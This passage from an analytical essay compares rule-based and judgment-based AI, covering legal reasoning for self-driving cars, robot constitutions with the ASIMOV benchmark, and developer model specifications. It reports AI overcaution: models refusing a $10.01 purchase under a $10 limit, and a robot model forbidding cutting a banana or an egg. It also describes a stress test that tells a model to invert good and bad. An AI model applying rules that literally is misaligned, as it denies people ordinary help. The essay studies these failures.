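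A language model can often also work out what a rule is for. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, borrow an example from the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, she told her young sons to stay out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and keep their bicycles off the front steps. They then ate the daisies on the dining table. A rule-based governor with Kerr's list would have allowed this, because nothing on the list forbids it. A language model with the same list would very probably object, since it has learned from a great deal of text about hosts and dinner parties. The person who writes the rules doesn't have to supply the context that the model gets from its training, but nobody has checked that context.

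### From a street scene to a manoeuvre

Roadworks, which caused Waymo trouble, are a good test of this approach. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, built a system that works out what Chinese traffic law requires in a given scene. They divided five legal documents into 310 provisions and described traffic scenes with 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". The system retrieves a provision only if all of that provision's tags fit the scene. A language model then lists what the retrieved provisions require the car to do and what they forbid. In a work zone, for instance, the car must slow down and must not park.

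Jian and colleagues' system stops there, without choosing a manoeuvre. An earlier one does choose. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, tested theirs on a photograph of a car approaching a work zone. It goes through five steps:

1. A model that handles both images and text describes the scene and writes a short search query.
2. A search program finds the most similar passages in city rules, state law, the driver's manual, court cases and a list of driving customs.
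3. The route planner says "forward", so the possible actions are to keep the same speed, speed up or slow down.
4. A language model discards the passages that don't apply, separates legal duties from safety advice, and marks each action as lawful or not and safe or not.
5. The system picks an action that is both lawful and safe, which here means going forward while slowing down.

Cai and colleagues' system did not need a work-zone rule written in code. It also classified accelerating over an empty crosswalk as lawful but unsafe, and accelerating towards one with pedestrians on it as unlawful. To move the system from Boston to Singapore, the researchers only had to replace the documents.

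On 30 invented scenarios, retrieving the rules raised the share of correct decisions from 76% to 100%. On real street images, the system got 32 of 35 right. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small, and Cai and colleagues based the invented scenarios on the regulations and the driver's manual, so the answers were likely to be in the documents the system searched. They also tested the system on the road at a Los Angeles campus while a human controlled the car. It took about two seconds to give a decision with a full explanation, or 0.67 seconds to give only the verdict and the rule numbers. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 metres in two seconds. Cai and colleagues therefore leave fast decisions, such as braking for a child, to other software.

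In Jian and colleagues' 2026 system, a language model chooses which tags belong to each provision. When they simply asked the model to do this, it found 96% of the right tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were right. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model often added "crosswalk", which could make the system leave out a rule about lights wherever there was no crosswalk. Training it on examples raised the share of its chosen tags that were right to 76%, and it still found 95% of the right tags.

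Jian and colleagues then compared the requirements it derived with ones people had written. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, it scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice the score of the best alternative. This is a weak test of safety, since "keep below 30" and "keep below 80" differ by only one word.

People also still code some context in advance through the tags. If none of the 227 tags covers funeral processions, a rule about them has no specific tag to use.

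In a field test, Jian and colleagues used their system to monitor 20 self-driving systems in a Chinese competition. More than half failed to give way properly to those with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures don't describe ordinary driving. Still, as in most of Waymo's recorded failures, the cars broke rules rather than obeying them too strictly.

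### Rules that disagree

When two rules apply, a model has to do more than find the right rule. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote about 70,000 multiple-choice questions for *DriveCombo*, based on the traffic codes of five countries, and tested 14 models on them. The easiest level involves a single rule. At the hardest level, one rule requires an action that another forbids. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

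| Model | One rule | Rules in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 43% |
| Human drivers | over 98% | over 98% |

Trouble interpreting images explains little of the drop. When the models received a written description instead of pictures, the best score on conflicts rose only to 47%. Extra training helped more, raising one small model's score from 35% to 60%. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

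Ma and colleagues determined the right answers by ranking the rules, so a conventional program with the same ranking and a correct description of the scene would resolve every conflict correctly. Engineers can also code exceptions in advance. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* gives the example of a ban on crossing a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". An engineer still has to define caution, and a language model could help with that. This doesn't justify having the model work out the ranking too, because people have already settled it.

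### Constitutions for robots

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted robots to avoid dangers too varied for anyone to list, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They gave a language model a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that it reads before judging what a robot is about to do. They generated most of the rules from pictures.

The process began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The first model then described several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The situation mattered because picking up the chainsaw might be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler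 clearing the table.

This produced far too many rules, so another program checked them one at a time and kept only those that the list didn't already cover and that didn't create an ethical conflict. A model could then amend the surviving rules by repeatedly generating a case where a rule gives a bad result and revising the rule to handle it. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which turns a prohibition into an instruction to weigh harms, much as the Zeroth Law did. The process automates the kind of revision that drafters make after an accident, but uses imagined cases instead.

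To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark from the altered pictures, American hospital injury reports and science-fiction dilemmas. The model receives an instruction in context and classifies whether it violates the constitution. The score is how often its answers match people's judgments of whether the instruction is undesirable. In a second, "adversary" test, the team tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to follow its constitution. This is meant to show how much the model's answers depend on the written rules.

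| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, Asimov's laws scored only 2.6 points below the best constitution, although they are about 800 times shorter. But they scored only 1.5 points above no constitution at all, so most of the good judgment came from the model. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the researchers had to ask a vaguer question when there was no constitution. On the injury questions alone, the laws slightly lowered one model's score and slightly raised another's.

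Detailed rules made much more difference in the adversary test. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" means the same thing to a model with inverted values, whereas "do not injure a human being" leaves more to interpretation. This is a good argument for using specific rules to protect against a model that somebody has tampered with.

Five rounds of amendments raised one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but amending the Three Laws made them worse. The best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so few people would read it. A set of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%, which seems a better trade-off between length and score.

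Language models can also apply rules too literally. In live video tests, one model correctly allowed cutting a banana with a knife and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion, it forbade cutting the banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues note that people disagree about this case. The rule against damaging fragile things was over-inclusive, and the model misapplied it even though it was written in plain English.

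The second version of the benchmark appeared in September 2025. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it added video and tasks involving a robot's physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced this version, found that models performed differently on text than on images and video and had trouble keeping to those limits. Small models and those with little time to compute generally did worse. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits at least 30% of the time. *ARC* also reports that Google DeepMind released a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026.

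Enforcing physical limits is a poor use of a language model's judgment. If a gripper can safely lift five kilograms, a conventional controller can block any heavier lift once it has the weight. A language model may help estimate a box's weight from a picture, but the controller should compare that estimate with the limit.

### When to make an exception

A model may understand a rule and still not know when people would accept breaking it. Jin, Levine and colleagues studied this in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) by writing short stories about three rules: don't jump the queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. The last rule was unfamiliar enough that a model could not just repeat a common opinion about it. People judged whether breaking the rule was acceptable in each story, and the models had to predict their answers.

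The models of the time did poorly. Jin and colleagues improved the results by first asking a model what the rule was for and who would gain or lose if somebody broke it. These questions are close to the ones Fuller thought a judge should ask about a statute. The method beat the best existing system by about 6 points on a standard accuracy measure, though many predictions were still wrong.

By 2025 the models were far more capable, but now the problem was that they sometimes followed rules too strictly. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral gave people and models a policy and a case where following it made little sense. In one case, a friend baking a birthday cake asks for flour and sets a $10 limit, but the shop charges $10.01. Most people bought the flour, but the models tended to refuse, even those that were good at reasoning.

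The flour example satisfies the first four steps of the context claim: the limit ignores how small the excess is, the size of the excess matters, the model registers this, and it applies the limit anyway. The only harm here is that no cake gets baked, but a company that uses such a model to order medical supplies could have a more serious problem.

Telling the models to apply an ethical theory didn't help, and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. Training them on people's decisions worked much better, especially when the examples included people's reasons. The models then made more humanlike exceptions in new kinds of cases too.

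This is good evidence that training can reduce literal-mindedness, but a model that agrees with most people can still be wrong. A friend would almost certainly forgive the extra cent, but a finance department might have set its limit to keep buyers from using their own judgment. A buyer who makes an exception there exercises authority that belongs to someone else. The model needs information about which kind of limit it has been given, because the number alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

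### Degrees of belief in moral theories

A machine could change how much it relies on rules, rather than learn exceptions from examples. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose a system that holds several moral theories at once and gives each a credence, or degree of belief. The credences might reflect how many people in a society favour each theory. Because surveys usually describe simplified cases, Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences to the facts of the real case.

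They discuss the ban on vehicles in the park and an ambulance coming for an injured person. The drafters of the rule didn't anticipate this, so the system should lower its credence in the theory that says to follow the rule. Their formula for the adjusted credence in theory *t* when judging action *x* is

*c*ₓ(*t*) = α × *g*₁(*x*, *t*) × … × *g*ₘ(*x*, *t*) × *c*(*t*)

where *c*(*t*) is the original credence, each *g* is a number between 0 and 1 for some feature of the situation, and α makes the credences add up to 1.

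Szabo and Modgil give no figures for the ambulance, but some invented ones show how it works. Say the system starts with a credence of 0.7 in following rules and 0.3 in judging by consequences. Because the situation is novel, it multiplies the first by 0.1 and leaves the second alone. That gives 0.07 and 0.3, which become 0.19 and 0.81 when scaled to add up to 1. The system then multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence and adds the results:

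| | Keep the ambulance out | Let it in |
|---|---|---|
| Score for following rules | 2 | 0 |
| Score for consequences | 0 | 3 |
| Total before adjustment | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Total after adjustment | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The adjustment can also favour rules. In Szabo and Modgil's main example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people may need. The robot has too little time to predict whether the blockade will last, so its credence in judging the insulin option by its consequences falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The simple rule to help whoever is in immediate danger then counts for more.

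This is a sensible account of why context matters when choosing between rules and calculation. But the result depends mostly on somebody deciding that the ambulance is novel and that novelty is worth 0.1. Writing an exception for ambulances into the rule would be simpler.

The formula has a stranger consequence, which Szabo and Modgil prove. Because credences can differ between actions, the system may choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In their example, one theory gives the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, and another gives them 4 and 3. Both prefer the insulin room. After adjustment, the second theory has a credence of 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.87 for the patient's, so the totals are

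0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.6,

and the robot goes to the patient.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't consider it a defect. It looks like one, because a patient's life shouldn't depend on where the second theory's scale starts, and here it does. If that theory scored the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the insulin room would still score one point higher, but the totals would be 1 and 0 and the robot would save the insulin.

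### What developers say about rules and judgment

Companies that build language models face the same choice when deciding how the models should behave, and two of them have published their reasoning. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But it says rules can't anticipate every situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose.

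Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't help the person, might come to put protecting itself above the person's needs. This concern is about how training generalises, so it doesn't apply to a car whose red-light rule is written in ordinary code.

Anthropic's constitution includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic argues that firm rules make sense when mistakes would be severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. The prohibitions limit what the model itself does and don't require it to stop others from doing the same things, so it can always obey all of them by refusing. This avoids the conflict in Asimov's First Law. A self-driving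 car on a freeway has no equally safe option, since stopping can itself cause a crash.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which it revised several times in 2025, relies more on a ranking. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer of an application, then the user's. Developers and users cannot override the top rules, which mostly forbid serious harms, but they can change many of the defaults below them. OpenAI says it aims to leave people as much freedom as it can while limiting harm. The ranking determines who may change a rule, much as Schauer thought rules should, but the model must still use judgment to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter.

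Both companies therefore combine firm rules with judgment, and differ mainly in how they organise the two. These documents describe what the companies intend and are not evidence that the models behave that way.

### What interpretation costs

The main objection to all these systems is that they take context into account but can't be checked as thoroughly as strict rules, which was much of the appeal of such rules. An engineer could check the small robot programs inspired by Asimov in every possible case, but nobody can list every situation that a language model might have to judge. Testing can show that failures are rare, but only up to a point. To be 95% confident that a model misreads a rule less than once in 10,000 cases, engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, all resembling the cases the model will handle in use. As with test drives, they might have to start again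 after every update, because the new model could interpret the same words differently.

The banana example illustrates the same point on a smaller scale. Anyone can read the rule about fragile items and still not know whether the model will let them make a fruit salad. An explanation helps less than it appears to, because a model can cite a real rule for a bad decision, as it did here.

Seo and Thorson raise a more basic difficulty. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they argue that whether someone has followed a rule correctly depends on a community that uses the rule and can point out mistakes. Traffic law has courts and police to do this. Many ethical rules have no agreed community, so people who object to a model's interpretation may have no common standard to appeal to. A model's interpretation is therefore easier to defend on the road than in a dispute about the value of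 life.

People also interpret rules, and nobody can prove a human driver correct either, as defenders of these systems can fairly point out. But people's mistakes are partly independent of one another, while thousands of cars running the same model may all misread the same sign on the same morning.

Having the model interpret the rules before the journey solves part of the problem. Jian and colleagues used their system to add legal requirements to maps of more than 1,500 kilometres of road in nine robotaxi areas in China and the United States. A lawyer could read and correct those requirements before any car relied on them, and an ordinary program could then enforce them the same way every time. This works for a no-turning rule at a particular junction, but not for police officers weaving across a freeway, because the car has to understand what is happening at the time. Jian and colleagues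 also leave open when a car may justifiably break the law, and suggest that future systems will need more flexible ways to decide.
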